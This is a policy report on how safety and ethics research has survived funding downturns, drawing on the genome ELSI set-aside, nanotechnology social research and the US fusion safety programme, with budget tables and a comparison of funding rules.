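# What happens to safety and ethics research when a technology boom cools

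## How safety and ethics research comes to depend on a boom

Safety and ethics research examines what harm a new technology could do, who would suffer it, and which designs, laws or customs would limit it. Governments and companies pay for much of this work from the same budgets that fund the technology's development. The best-known case is the Human Genome Project, an international effort that mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Its American funders spent a fixed share of their genome money studying the social effects of genetics. Nanotechnology programmes, which engineer materials at scales of about 100 nanometres or less, adopted this approach after 2000, and artificial intelligence companies now employ their own safety and ethics staff.

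The arrangement brings researchers in early, while designs can still change, but it also makes their salaries depend on how well the technology they study is doing. When a boom ends, legislatures cut budgets, investors leave, and newspapers turn to other subjects. Fusion, genomics and nanotechnology have each been through some version of this. What happened to their safety and ethics research is the best available evidence of what a downturn might do to the same work in AI.

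### The set-aside

A set-aside is a share of a research programme's budget that managers or legislators reserve for studying the programme's risks or social effects. The first large one was in the American genome budget, where it began at 3% and rose to 5%. In *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) call the reasoning behind it "the ELSI hypothesis", after the American term for research on ethical, legal and social implications. The hypothesis was that a formal set-aside within the genome budget would be the best way to produce informed policy about the genome. Other countries reserved similar shares. The Dutch government put €189 million into genomics in 2001 and earmarked 4% of it, about €7.6 million, for social and ethical study, while Norwegian biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes allocated between 2% and 5%.

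A general promise to study social effects is a much weaker commitment. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which has coordinated federal nanotechnology research since 2001, made such a promise from the start. In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) estimated that the National Science Foundation spent about $10 million on social research in the first four years, less than 0.4% of the roughly $2.7 billion in federal spending on nanotechnology.

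Funding also determines who does the research. Bennett and Sarewitz, two science policy scholars, searched the citation indexes for the social sciences and humanities and found hardly any academic interest in nanotechnology during the 1990s. Popular interest grew first, with press mentions of the word rising from 183 in 1999 to 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. Scholars of science and society began studying the subject around 2001, when federal grants became available, and Bennett and Sarewitz concluded that the funding commitment had created the field. Genomics had a similar start. Dolan and colleagues report that almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology existed before the genome set-aside, apart from some narrow technology assessments and sociological studies. A field created by funding may not disappear when the funding ends, since people who have built careers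 on the subject may find other ways to continue.

### Why the backers of a technology pay

James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the first head of the genome project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced the American set-aside on his own initiative at a press conference in 1988. Juengst, the first chief of the resulting programme, recalled in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that the congressional subcommittee in charge of NIH funding was as surprised as everyone else. Watson later told the Academy of Achievement in an interview that the set-aside was "probably the wisest thing" he had done in a decade, and spoke of his worry about a "genetic underclass" of people born with unlucky genes.

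That is Watson's own account of his motives, given after the decision had earned him credit. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the programme's working group and resigned in protest in 1996, gave a less flattering one. According to Dolan and colleagues, she reported Watson as saying that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", headed by the former child star Shirley Temple Black. Andrews had fallen out with the genome centre by then, and the remark sounds at least partly like a joke. Boyer and McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, leave open the question of Watson's motives, although both directed the programme from the 1990s and had good reason to defend its founder.

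Whether or not Watson was sincere, he needed Congress to vote billions of dollars. Cook-Deegan's *A New Social Contract* (1994), a chapter in a political history of the genome project, describes the pressure that had built up before the press conference. Edwin Froelich, physician adviser to Senator Orrin Hatch, feared that the research would lead to more prenatal diagnosis and more abortions. He let NIH officials know that he wanted explicit attention to ethics and that the human genetics programme would be in jeopardy without it. The Department of Energy, the project's other American funder, faced public pressure. At a hearing in 1989, Senator Al Gore told one of its officials that a set-aside would signal whether the department was serious. In Juengst's words, the department was then "embarrassed into" giving 3%.

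The project's backers had reason to worry about losing support. In an earlier study, *The Human Genome Project* (1991), Cook-Deegan pointed out that the project was largely the creation of the biologists who wanted it, that no patients' lobby supported it, and that public fear of genetic information could break up the consensus in its favour.

The main fear in nanotechnology was that consumers would turn against it. People in the field constantly brought up genetically modified food, an industry that had been damaged by public hostility. In Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology's Promise and Its Potential Problems* (2004), Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, cited the genome set-aside as an example to follow and the modified-food companies, which had belittled people's concerns, as one to avoid. Stanley Williams of Hewlett-Packard called public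 hostility "the biggest danger we face in this field". Michael Honda, a member of the House science committee, urged colleagues to deal with possible harms before they occurred, which had not been done with modified foods. David Rejeski, director of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, warned a Senate subcommittee that shoppers might one day look for a "No-Nano" label. Schummer's *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology*, a philosopher's study of the groups with a stake in the debate, traces the American initiative's early funding for social research to the modified-food disaster and the arguments over the genome.

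Some insiders thought social research would provoke the public alarm it was meant to prevent. Physics Today's *The larger world of nano* reports that some directors worried it would alert the public to risks without teaching it about benefits. A senior NIH official had raised the same objection with Watson in 1990, asking why anyone would "put the cat on TV".

These motives fade at different speeds. A scientist's private concern protects the money for as long as that scientist controls the budget. The need to win votes is greatest before a legislature has committed itself, and fear of a backlash makes sense only while the public is watching. Both can fade when a boom does, whatever the quality of the research. Support for ethics funding could grow for a time instead, since the leaders of a struggling programme may want to cite that funding in their defence before a sceptical committee, but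 this is a weak basis for funding a research field.

Depending on a boom for funding affects which questions researchers study as well as their pay. Juengst acknowledges that the genome set-aside was based on the assumption that genome research was valuable, so it could not fund work on whether the project deserved its money. To keep its independence, the Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, chose not to apply for grants from the programme. A group that takes no money from the set-aside loses no funding when the set-aside shrinks, but it has to find its income elsewhere.

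### Safety research and ethics research

Safety research studies the physical or technical ways a technology fails or does damage. It includes toxicology for new materials, accident analysis for reactors, and tests of AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Ethics and social research studies who gains and who loses, who has the right to know or decide what, and what the law should allow. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Society & Safety* page makes the same distinction, between "environmental, health, and safety implications" and "societal dimensions".

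The nanotechnology debate of 2004 shows how differently safety research and ethics research proceed. Researchers had expected fullerenes, ball-shaped molecules of carbon, to be inert. Tests suggested that the molecules collected in the brains of fish, and Colvin told Physics Today that they were not inert but could easily be made non-toxic. A chemist can act on a result like that the same week, which is why Colvin could say that such tests made nanotechnology more powerful rather than threatening it. The same article lists questions about whether tiny sensors would end privacy and how cheap mass manufacture would affect jobs. Laboratory tests can't settle those questions, and the people who could act on an answer are mostly legislators, employers and voters.

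Safety research appears to have received much more money than social research. Physics Today reported that 11% of the NNI's $961 million for 2004, or about $106 million, went to research on health and the environment. Bennett and Sarewitz put social research at $10 million over four years. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sources and "health and the environment" may include useful applications, such as cleaning up pollutants, as well as tests for harm. The two subjects are also planned separately. According to the National Law Review, the 2024 federal strategy for nanotechnology safety tracks six areas, including measuring nanomaterials and human exposure, risk assessment and computer modelling, and covers ethical, legal and social questions in a separate review.

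Ethics research can be as practical as toxicology. Boyer and McEwen describe seven studies that the genome programme funded, after a 1991 call for proposals, on how to offer screening for carriers of cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease. The findings informed a consensus conference in 1997 and then the guidelines of two medical colleges. If the two kinds of work fare differently in a downturn, the reason is more likely to be the number of customers each has. Manufacturers, insurers and regulators can use toxicity figures in bad years as well as good ones, while an ethics project often has only one customer, the programme that commissioned it.

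### How a boom cools

Cooling means a fall in a technology's funding, in the public and political attention it receives, or in both.

In the simplest case, a legislature cuts a programme's funding or investors withdraw, and engineers and safety researchers lose their jobs at the same time. Fusion research has had budget cuts like this.

Sometimes a technology keeps its funding after attention moves elsewhere. American nanotechnology is the clearest example. The *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* records a request of $2.2 billion, the largest in the history of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), more than twenty years after the word became common in newspapers. Yet the initiative's *Program Component Area* list, which sets out its budget categories, includes education and societal dimensions only from 2006 to 2012. The category for environment, health and safety also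 began in 2006 and is still in use. Social research therefore lost its own budget category while the technology remained well funded. This does not prove that spending on social research ended, and several technical categories also disappeared in 2012.

Ethics funding set as a percentage of a research budget can also fall behind when a technology becomes ordinary, even if the budget holds steady. Dolan and colleagues describe genome science as having spread from the laboratory into medical practice and daily life. Once hospitals and ancestry-testing firms pay for sequencing out of their own revenue, the research programme makes up a shrinking part of what people do with genes. The ethical questions have moved to clinics, courtrooms and insurance offices, where no one has set aside money to study them.

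### What counts as survival

This report uses four measures to judge whether a research field survived: money, people, knowledge and influence. One measure isn't enough, because a field can still have an effect after its budget is cut, and a field that keeps its funding can lose its purpose.

Safety and ethics research depends on money and people. The money matters both as a yearly sum and as a share of the wider programme, since a steady 5% of a shrinking programme is still a cut. The people are the researchers who keep working on the subject and the students who could replace them. Dolan and colleagues report that the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) spent about $4 million on training in 2020, or 18% of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Such spending is easy to cut because the effects take years to show.

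Knowledge consists of the findings, methods and data that others can still use. It may go unused for a long time. Boyer and McEwen recall that early projects on genetic enhancement and inheritable changes to DNA struck some people as fanciful, and that the same work now informs debate over CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. Influence means changes in law, professional standards or laboratory practice, and is the hardest of the four to establish. The United States passed its law against genetic discrimination in 2008, five years after the genome project finished, and both Dolan and colleagues and Boyer and McEwen give ELSI research part of the credit. They have good grounds, but all of them have worked in or for the field, and many other things contribute to the passage of a law.

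### Four funding rules in a downturn

How much research funding survives a downturn depends heavily on the rule used to set it. The dollar figures in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Funding rule | Before the fall | The fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% set-aside | $20 million a year from a $400 million programme | Programme cut by 40%, to $240 million | $12 million a year |
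| Fixed-term grant | The agreed yearly sum | Any cut to the wider programme | The same sum until the end date, then nothing |
| Discretionary team | Whatever managers approve | None needed | Anything from the full sum to nothing |
| Endowment paying out 5% | $50 million a year from $1 billion | Assets halve, to $500 million | $25 million a year, or about $41.7 million in the first year with a three-year average |

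If a set-aside for research stays at a fixed percentage of a programme's budget, a 40% cut to the programme also cuts the research by 40%. With a 5% set-aside, for example, research funding might fall from $20 million to $12 million. If managers under pressure also lower the share to 2%, it falls to $4.8 million, a 76% loss.

A statutory floor, meaning a minimum share of funding set in law, guards against that second loss because managers cannot lower it on their own. For the genome programme, the U.S. Code's *Title 42* requires the director of NHGRI to spend "not less than 5 percent" of the institute's research appropriation on proposals about ethical and legal issues. Because the floor is a proportion rather than a fixed sum, it gives no protection when Congress cuts the whole institute's budget, and Congress can also repeal it. If too few ethics proposals meet the legal requirements in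 a given year, the director may certify this to two congressional committees, and the 5% minimum then lapses for those proposals. A field that had already lost its researchers could in principle lose its floor this way.

A fixed-term centre is a research centre that runs on a grant with a known end date. The National Science Foundation's plan for a Center for Nanotechnology in Society, which Bennett and Sarewitz describe, offered about $2.6 million a year for five years, with a possible extension of five more. If the funder honours the agreement, a crash in the second year does not affect the centre's funding in the third. The centre is at risk when the grant ends, because it must persuade a funder to pay again and the subject may have gone out of fashion. Even a healthy budget for the underlying technology does not help it then. Because the staff know the end date, they can look for other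 posts or funders before it arrives.

A discretionary team has no such date. It exists only as long as the managers of its host organisation choose to pay for it. The usual example is a safety or ethics group inside a company. Its budget may grow faster than any set-aside while managers favour it, but they can also close it in a year of record profits because of a new strategy, a change of chief executive or a quarrel over its findings. Its future is the hardest to predict from outside because no formula ties its income to how well the technology is doing.

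An endowment is a stock of invested money from which an institution spends a small part each year. With a 5% payout, $1 billion provides $50 million a year, and if the assets halve, so does the payout. Many endowments make the drop more gradual by paying 5% of their average value over three years. In the first year after the fall, the average of $1 billion, $1 billion and $500 million is about $833 million, so the payout is $41.7 million. If the assets stay at $500 million, the payout falls to $33.3 million the next year and $25 million the year after. Averaging gives the institution two years to cut spending gradually, but in the first year it draws more than 8% of the reduced fund.

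Governments rarely endow research into the harms of a technology, though they could. The title of the U.S. Code that provides only the yearly share for genome ethics also permits research endowments at certain centres that study minority health. Private donors endow research more readily, but how secure that research is depends on what the fund holds. An endowment spread across many industries would lose little if one technology collapsed. One that consists of shares in the companies driving a boom would fall with them, leaving the research as exposed as if a set-aside funded it.

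## Fusion safety research through the budget cuts and the return of investors

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, usually the heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. The fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees Celsius, at which it is a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles. Most experiments hold the plasma in place with magnets, often in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Safety researchers study three main hazards. Tritium is radioactive and seeps through solids, including metal pipes. Neutrons from the reaction make the surrounding steel, dust and coolant radioactive, a process called activation. The machine also stores a great deal of energy in its magnets, hot structures and pressurised coolants. In an accident, that energy could breach the walls and carry radioactive material out.

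The United States has funded fusion research since 1951 and a dedicated fusion safety programme since 1979. That programme has been through two deep budget cuts and, in the 2020s, a rush of private investment.

### The rise and fall of the federal budget

Federal funding for fusion multiplied in the 1970s, when energy shortages made Congress want a long-term alternative. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history by the Congressional Research Service, gives each year's appropriation in 2000 dollars.

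| Fiscal year | Appropriation, $ million | In year-2000 dollars, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 30 | 123 |
| 1977 | 312 | 815 |
| 1984 | 471 | 739 |
| 1991 | 275 | 336 |
| 1995 | 373 | 411 |
| 1996 | 244 | 263 |
| 1999 | 230 | 235 |

In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, Dean calls the 1970s the "Golden Age" of fusion. It ended with a 1980 law that set a goal of demonstrating fusion power by 2000.

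The money to meet that goal never came. The Reagan administration spared fusion at first, asking for $460 million in its first budget while cutting its request for renewable energy research by more than half. Its fusion requests then fell from $483 million for 1985 to $333 million for 1987, and in several years Congress gave less than the administration asked for. By 1991 the budget was 59% below its 1977 peak after inflation. Rowberg found that throughout this period congressional committees kept praising fusion in much the same language they had used in the 1960s.

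The fiscal 1996 cut was faster. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that fusion had received about $9 billion over 40 years, and that conservative Republicans had come to see the programme as too speculative because even a prototype plant was projected to take another $10 billion and 40 years. Congress told the Department of Energy to concentrate on the underlying science. The department cancelled a planned tokamak and stopped planning a demonstration power plant.

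Accounts differ on the size of the cut. Rowberg's text gives 40%, but the table in the same document shows 34% before adjusting for inflation and 36% after. The 40% figure fits the two years from 1995 to 1997, and *Fusion Advisory Committee Considers the Future* (1996), an article in FYI, the American Institute of Physics' policy news service, uses it for that period.

### The Idaho programme's money and people

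The Department of Energy set up its Fusion Safety Program in 1979, near the peak of the boom, and chose its Idaho laboratory, now Idaho National Laboratory, to lead it. Safety had no line of its own in the department's summary fusion budget, and the programme depended on what fusion managers chose to spend each year. This made it more like a discretionary team than a programme with reserved funds.

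The Department of Energy's *FY 1997 Congressional Budget Request* shows how Idaho's funding compared with that of Princeton, the largest fusion laboratory, and of the whole programme. The figures are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| | 1995 | 1996 | Change, 1995–96 | 1997 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho laboratory | 3.2 | 2.7 | −15% | 2.3 |
| Princeton laboratory | 118.7 | 60.4 | −49% | 67.8 |
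| Whole fusion programme | 333.3 | 227.4 | −32% | 255.6 |

In the year of the crisis, funding for Idaho's safety work fell by about half the percentage that the fusion programme's did. The department then proposed a partial recovery for the programme as a whole but another 15% cut for Idaho. Under that plan, Idaho would have lost 28% over the two years, slightly more than the programme's 23%.

These totals cover all of Idaho's fusion work, but they are probably close to its safety spending. In *Idaho Lab Lands Fusion Project* (2000), a newsletter article, Idaho manager Kathryn McCarthy describes the laboratory's fusion programme up to then as strictly safety oriented. The totals leave out safety research at other sites, including a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that studied laser-driven fusion.

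The annual reports give some idea of who stayed. *Fusion Safety Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 1992* (Holland, Cadwallader and colleagues, 1993) lists seven authors. The report for 1996 lists eleven, including five of the original seven. A sixth, Steven Piet, was by then leading safety analysis for an international reactor project. The programme may have lost technicians and junior staff who were never listed as authors, but most of its experienced researchers kept working on fusion safety after the budget fell. Lee Cadwallader and Brad Merrill, both listed on the 1992 report, were still publishing on Idaho's fusion laboratory more than two decades later (Cadwallader, Merrill and colleagues, 2017).

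### What the researchers kept doing

*Status Of Safety And Environmental Activities In The US Fusion Program* (Petti, Reyes and colleagues, 2004) describes how a fusion safety assessment traces radioactive material from the machine to the people living nearby. Analysts first calculate how much radioactive material a design would contain. Researchers heat samples of the reactor's materials in air or steam, because hot metal oxidises and the oxide can drift away as fine particles. The computer code MELCOR then models how heat, dust and gas move through the building. Sandia National Laboratories wrote it for accidents in fission reactors, and researchers in Idaho have been adapting it to fusion since 1995. Finally, analysts calculate the radiation dose from whatever escapes.

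The results can change a design. For FIRE, a proposed American experiment, government guidance on emergencies required analysts to assume unfavourable weather when they estimated how far a release would spread. The safety team limited the tritium that could escape from FIRE's systems to 13 grams, to stay below the dose at which the site would need an evacuation plan. In studies of laser fusion plants, assuming unfavourable rather than typical weather raised the estimated dose about tenfold. The researchers also found that for some materials, including mercury, lead and beryllium, chemical poisoning was a greater danger to the public than radiation.

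This work continued in the year of the cut. *Fusion Safety Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 1996* (Longhurst, Anderl and colleagues, 1996) describes new equipment for firing deuterium into heated samples, steam tests on irradiated beryllium, and two new federal safety standards for magnetic fusion facilities, drafted under Idaho's lead. It also reports that in experiments at Los Alamos, the amount of tritium trapped in beryllium hardly depended on how intensely the plasma bombarded it, which contradicted the usual theory. The Idaho team built a new model with TMAP, its code for tracking tritium through materials, and used it to estimate that the beryllium lining of a large reactor would collect about 30 grams of tritium, compared with kilograms in earlier estimates.

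The large reactor was ITER, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia were then designing together. Most of Idaho's work in 1996 was for ITER, which needed a safety case before any country could agree to host it. That need probably explains much of the programme's resilience, since cutting the safety analysis would have delayed a design the department had promised its partners it would finish.

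The arrangement left Idaho vulnerable when Congress directed the department to leave ITER at the end of its design commitment in July 1998. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the Department of Energy's Office of Fusion Energy Sciences* (2001), spending on fusion engineering fell from $58.3 million in 1998 to $27.8 million in 2000, although the total fusion budget rose over the same period. The council's figures do not separate safety from other engineering, so they do not show Idaho's own loss.

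Idaho came out of this period with a better laboratory. Los Alamos was to close its tritium test facility, and in 2000 the department chose Idaho to host a replacement, now called the Safety and Tritium Applied Research facility, or STAR. The plan included moving the Tritium Plasma Experiment, which had produced the surprising beryllium result, from Los Alamos to Idaho. STAR covers 4,000 square feet and has a limit of 1.6 grams of tritium, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Fusion Energy* page. David Petti, who led the safety programme, attributed the award to its technical reputation and its record of meeting milestones, and said nobody had envisioned the project a year earlier.

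Idaho's fusion safety group could gain from another laboratory's closure because it still had people licensed and trained to handle tritium. It also belonged to a larger laboratory that worked on fission. MELCOR came from fission research, and Glen Longhurst, a safety researcher in the group, pointed out that the tritium work might help the laboratory dispose of worn-out beryllium parts from its fission test reactor. When a technology is out of favour, a laboratory has a reason to keep the safety group working on it if the group is also useful elsewhere.

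### No ethics programme to cut

Fusion does not appear to have had an ethics set-aside. The 1997 budget request lists safety as one of several areas of technology research, but neither it nor the budget lines for 2025 to 2027 include a line for ethical or social questions. Rowberg identified nine themes in 42 years of congressional reports on fusion, including cost, foreign competition and the size of the machines, but not ethics or safety. The Department of Energy knew the model well because it had agreed to a percentage set-aside for ethics in genome research. Individual scholars may have studied the ethics of fusion with other funding, but there was no programme comparable to the one in genomics. Fusion is therefore evidence about whether engineering safety work can survive a downturn, but not about whether an ethics programme would have survived.

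The closest thing to a broad social assessment came from a committee led by John Holdren, an energy scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The committee, known as ESECOM, published its final report in 1989, when the fusion budget had already fallen by more than 40% from its peak. It applied the same economic and safety models to eight fusion plant designs, two fusion-fission hybrids, and four fission plants, which made it possible to see how a safer choice of material would affect the price of electricity.

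ESECOM concluded that fusion could produce electricity at a cost comparable to fission's, with significant safety and environmental advantages. A well-designed plant could protect its neighbours in an accident largely through its physical properties rather than emergency equipment, and could produce much less waste that needs deep burial. The committee said these advantages were possible but depended on design, especially on using materials that neutrons do not make strongly radioactive. A plant made of the wrong steel would lose much of the benefit, and Idaho and its partners were still working on suitable materials in 2004.

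ESECOM compared reactors but did not ask who should decide where a plant goes or what its neighbours are owed, and such questions kept coming up in engineering work. Petti and colleagues found that designers could sometimes choose between a small amount of highly radioactive waste and a large amount of weakly radioactive waste. They doubted that the public understood the difference and called the choice "worthy of community discussion and debate". The engineers could only recommend that debate, but an ethics programme could have organised it.

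### Investors return

Private funding for fusion was generally below $300 million a year until 2020, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Fusion Energy* (2025). In fiscal 2022, private funding passed $3 billion, with about 60% going to a single American company. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 53 companies reported raising $2.2 billion in 2025, nearly three times the federal fusion science budget for that year.

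In the Energy Act of 2020, Congress also directed the Department of Energy to work towards commercial fusion, reversing the emphasis on basic science it had imposed in 1996. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, produced the first fusion reaction to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the fuel. Microsoft and Google, looking for electricity for their data centres, have both agreed to buy power from fusion plants that have not yet been built.

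Safety research that continued through decades of tight budgets should prove useful in a boom like this one, because companies now want to build machines that hold tritium and regulators have to decide what to require of them. *Reflections on Fusion's History* makes the general argument that a programme's "degree of readiness" when an unexpected opportunity arrives is critical to how much it gains.

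### A separate set of rules for fusion

In 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, voted to regulate fusion under a different framework from fission. Axios (2023) reported that the decision could spare fusion the slow licensing that has long hindered conventional nuclear power.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a fission plant needs a reactor licence, while a fusion company needs a licence to possess and handle the radioactive material its machine produces or uses, which the law calls byproduct material. The commission's approach groups fusion machines with particle accelerators. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 wrote the distinction between fission and fusion into law by defining a "fusion machine" and confirming that such machines do not require a reactor licence.

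The change also affects who regulates fusion. The NRC has agreements with 39 states that let them license most radioactive materials themselves, so a state agency might approve a fusion plant instead of the NRC. Washington's health department has already allowed Helion, which has promised to supply Microsoft with power by 2028, to operate its test machine. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak in Massachusetts, plans a power plant in Virginia, where the state would also do the licensing.

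On 26 February 2026 the commission published its proposed fusion rule, along with draft guidance, and asked for public comment. A 2019 law gives it until the end of 2027 to complete its rules for advanced reactors, a category that includes fusion machines. The proposal covers the designs that companies are building now, and the commission said it did not intend the rule for speculative technologies that differ greatly from them.

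### Whether anyone used the old expertise

The safety programme may have helped bring about the lighter rules, but this is unproven. ESECOM and the Idaho researchers spent decades building the case that a fusion plant's hazards were smaller than a fission plant's and of a different kind, and the NRC's decision fits that case. But the Congressional Research Service traces the rule through statutes and commission documents and does not mention Idaho's research.

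The use of this research in publicly funded fusion is much better documented. In the 1990s, ITER's designers relied on Idaho's accident analysis. After the United States returned to the project, Petti and colleagues expected much of the programme's future ITER work to go into winning regulatory approval, including checking the computer codes that would support the safety case.

There is more evidence that fusion safety research is available to private companies than that they use it. Idaho National Laboratory describes a current project that joins MELCOR to TMAP and studies how often fusion components fail, with the aim of supporting "industrial design and licensing, as appropriate". The description does not name a company or regulator that has used the results. Fusion start-ups could also pay for safety analysis with vouchers from INFUSE, a federal programme that gives them access to expertise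 at national laboratories and universities.

Fusion companies may not want much safety research yet. Most are still trying to make their machines work, and a firm will usually buy only as much accident analysis as its regulator requires. The lighter licence could reduce that demand, but it could also create demand from state health departments, which may have no one who can check a company's tritium calculations. Idaho National Laboratory is an obvious place for a department to ask for help, though the department would need a budget for it.

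Tritium expertise has meanwhile become commercially valuable. The world's supply of tritium is too small to fuel a fleet of power plants, so most designs would have to make their own in a lithium-bearing layer around the plasma called a breeding blanket. Nobody has yet demonstrated one on a large scale. Several of Idaho's current projects study how to extract tritium from blankets and recycle it quickly. A plant that recycles its fuel faster can hold less of it, which makes the plant cheaper to fuel and less dangerous in an accident. This overlap has helped keep the old safety laboratory busy, but part of the demand for its skills comes from people whose main concern is fuel.

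Idaho's capacity remains small compared with the industry that might need it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Fusion research at INL's STAR lab* describes a small team, even though STAR is the largest programme that the department's Office of Science funds at the laboratory. A few experienced people were enough to maintain the codes and methods through the cuts, but it is less clear that they could serve dozens of companies applying for licences in the same few years.

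### Public money for safety and for the public

The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $755.3 million for fusion science, down from the $805.7 million Congress provided for 2026. Funding for partnerships with private companies would grow from $100 million to $135 million, and funding for research on fuel and blankets from $56.2 million to $89 million. The American contribution to ITER, which has long been the main customer for fusion safety analysis, would fall from $170.7 million to $77.5 million while the department reconsiders the project's place in its strategy.

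Safety analysis has no budget line of its own, and it had none in the summary budget of 1997. Some of the money for materials and fuel research presumably pays for it, but the budget doesn't show how much. A member of Congress could not use the budget to check whether safety spending had kept pace with the boom. A published set-aside would at least have given critics a figure to track.

Public engagement receives even less funding. The department's fusion outreach shares a budget line called "Other Research" with postdoctoral posts, infrastructure and environmental monitoring. The whole line received $3.7 million in 2026, less than 0.5% of the fusion budget, and the department requested $6.3 million for 2027. Such outreach mostly explains fusion to the public. The Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the department or the National Science Foundation funds any work on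 what the public thinks of commercial fusion.

The limited evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office, which held three focus groups for a 2023 study. Participants said they would want sufficient regulatory oversight before they were comfortable with a fusion plant in their community. Some worried about radioactivity or about living close to a plant, although they had similar worries about coal. They also wanted government and industry to talk to communities where a plant might go. The Congressional Research Service suggested in February 2026 that Congress consider paying for such work. By then the planning commission in Chesterfield County, Virginia, had approved a permit for Commonwealth Fusion Systems to build its power plant there.

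## The American genome ethics programme, 1988 to 2026

Unlike fusion, genomics had ethics funding. In the United States it came from NIH and the Department of Energy, which ran the American part of the Human Genome Project together and each set aside money for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). NIH still runs its programme through its genome institute, NHGRI, in 2026, 23 years after the project finished, but the Department of Energy gave its own no money after 2011. Both programmes began with the same subject, but only NIH's had a minimum share written into law, so comparing them gives some idea of how much a legal minimum helps keep such research funded.

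### From a promise to a law

Historians disagree about when James Watson first promised funding for ethics. Dolan and colleagues date his press conference to October 1988, but *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of ‘embedded ELSI’* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes two in September. At the first, Watson promised "considerable emphasis" on ethics and recalled how Germany had misused genetics before the war. Days later he told a reporter that ethics would get up to 3% of the genome money. At a congressional hearing that year, which Watson attended, the bioethicist Thomas Murray urged Congress, federal agencies and private foundations to support research and public debate on the problems the project would bring.

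In 1989, Senator Al Gore pressed the Department of Energy for a set-aside. He wanted "a comparable commitment of money" to that of NIH, but not a copy of its programme. The department's set-aside stayed at 3%, while NIH's reached 5% in 1991.

The two agencies also set up a joint working group to guide their grant programmes and develop policy options. Nancy Wexler, a psychologist who studied Huntington's disease, chaired it. The agencies paid for its activities out of their administrative budgets, separately from the research grants.

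Neither agency's share was legally binding at first. In June 1993, Congress wrote the 5% minimum into law for NIH but not for the Department of Energy. By then the funding was more vulnerable to cuts than it had been under Watson, who had resigned in 1992 during a dispute over gene patenting. The journal Science reported in 1993 that critics were asking what the programme had produced after four years and $20 million. Watson's successor, Francis Collins, might have responded by lowering NIH's share, but the law prevented that.

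### Three decades of NIH funding

The 1990 and 2023 figures below come from NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*, an overview for researchers. The other figures come from Dolan and colleagues. The last column shows all the figures adjusted for inflation using the US consumer price index.

| Fiscal year | ELSI budget, $ million | In 2023 dollars, $ million |
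|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.57 | 3.7 |
| 2016 | 18.9 | 24.0 |
| 2018 | 21 | 25.5 |
| 2019 | 21 | 25.0 |
| 2020 | 22 | 25.9 |
| 2021 | 23 | 25.9 |
| 2023 | 23.53 | 23.5 |

Adjusted for inflation, the 2023 budget was more than six times the first year's, but most of the growth came before 2016, and the 2023 budget was worth about 9% less than the 2021 budget. A floor set as a percentage of a wider budget protects against inflation only if that budget keeps up with prices.

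NHGRI has spent very little above the legal minimum on ELSI research. Between 2018 and 2021, this research received between 5.1% and 5.4% of the institute's extramural budget, the money it gives to researchers elsewhere. In 2021 that meant $23 million out of $437 million. At the original 3%, the programme would have received about $13 million. The institute's directors were free to exceed the minimum but hardly did, which suggests that the minimum determined the budget.

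This was a mild test of a statutory funding floor, because NHGRI's budget never collapsed. Its extramural budget grew from $391 million to $437 million between 2018 and 2021, and the institute faced nothing close to the 1996 cut in which fusion lost a third of its funding. Nobody knows how well the ELSI programme would have coped with 5% of a much smaller budget.

The project that had justified the programme eventually ended. The 1993 law refers to ethical and legal issues "associated with the genome project", so a director could then have argued that the issues were over too. NHGRI kept funding the research, but the Department of Energy eventually made a similar argument and closed its programme.

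### How the Department of Energy's programme ended

The Department of Energy's programme was always smaller than NHGRI's. By the end of fiscal 1999 it had spent $18.2 million, compared with more than $58 million at NHGRI. It had only one member of staff, and in 2000 an advisory group to both agencies urged the department to hire more. Its grants still produced some influential work. The department's *HGP Research Area* page lists a genetics course for medical professionals, studies of families at risk of inherited disease, and a model Genetic Privacy Act that George Annas of Boston University wrote in 1995 to help legislators.

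The Department of Energy had come to genetics through its research on radiation and health. In the 2000s it turned to microbes and plants that could make fuel, store carbon or clean up polluted ground, and in 2007 it set up three bioenergy research centres that together received $75 million a year. The department's *FY 2010 Congressional Budget* lists the ELSI programme's new topics as bioenergy, synthetic biology (the redesign of living organisms) and nanotechnology. The programme received $5 million a year from 2008 to 2010, compared with an average of about $1.8 million a year in the 1990s.

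Little of that money was open to new applicants. According to a 2009 Department of Energy web page, the programme's latest call for proposals was in early 2007. The department received 51 preliminary applications, invited 12 full proposals and funded five. By 2009 it was not accepting new proposals.

The programme's funding then fell to zero in two years, while the department's spending on genomic science rose. The figures are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

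| Fiscal year | ELSI | Genomic science |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 5.0 | 164.1 |
| 2009 | 5.0 | 169.9 |
| 2010 | 5.0 | 165.6 |
| 2011 | 1.0 | 176.9 |
| 2012 | 0 | 184.0 |
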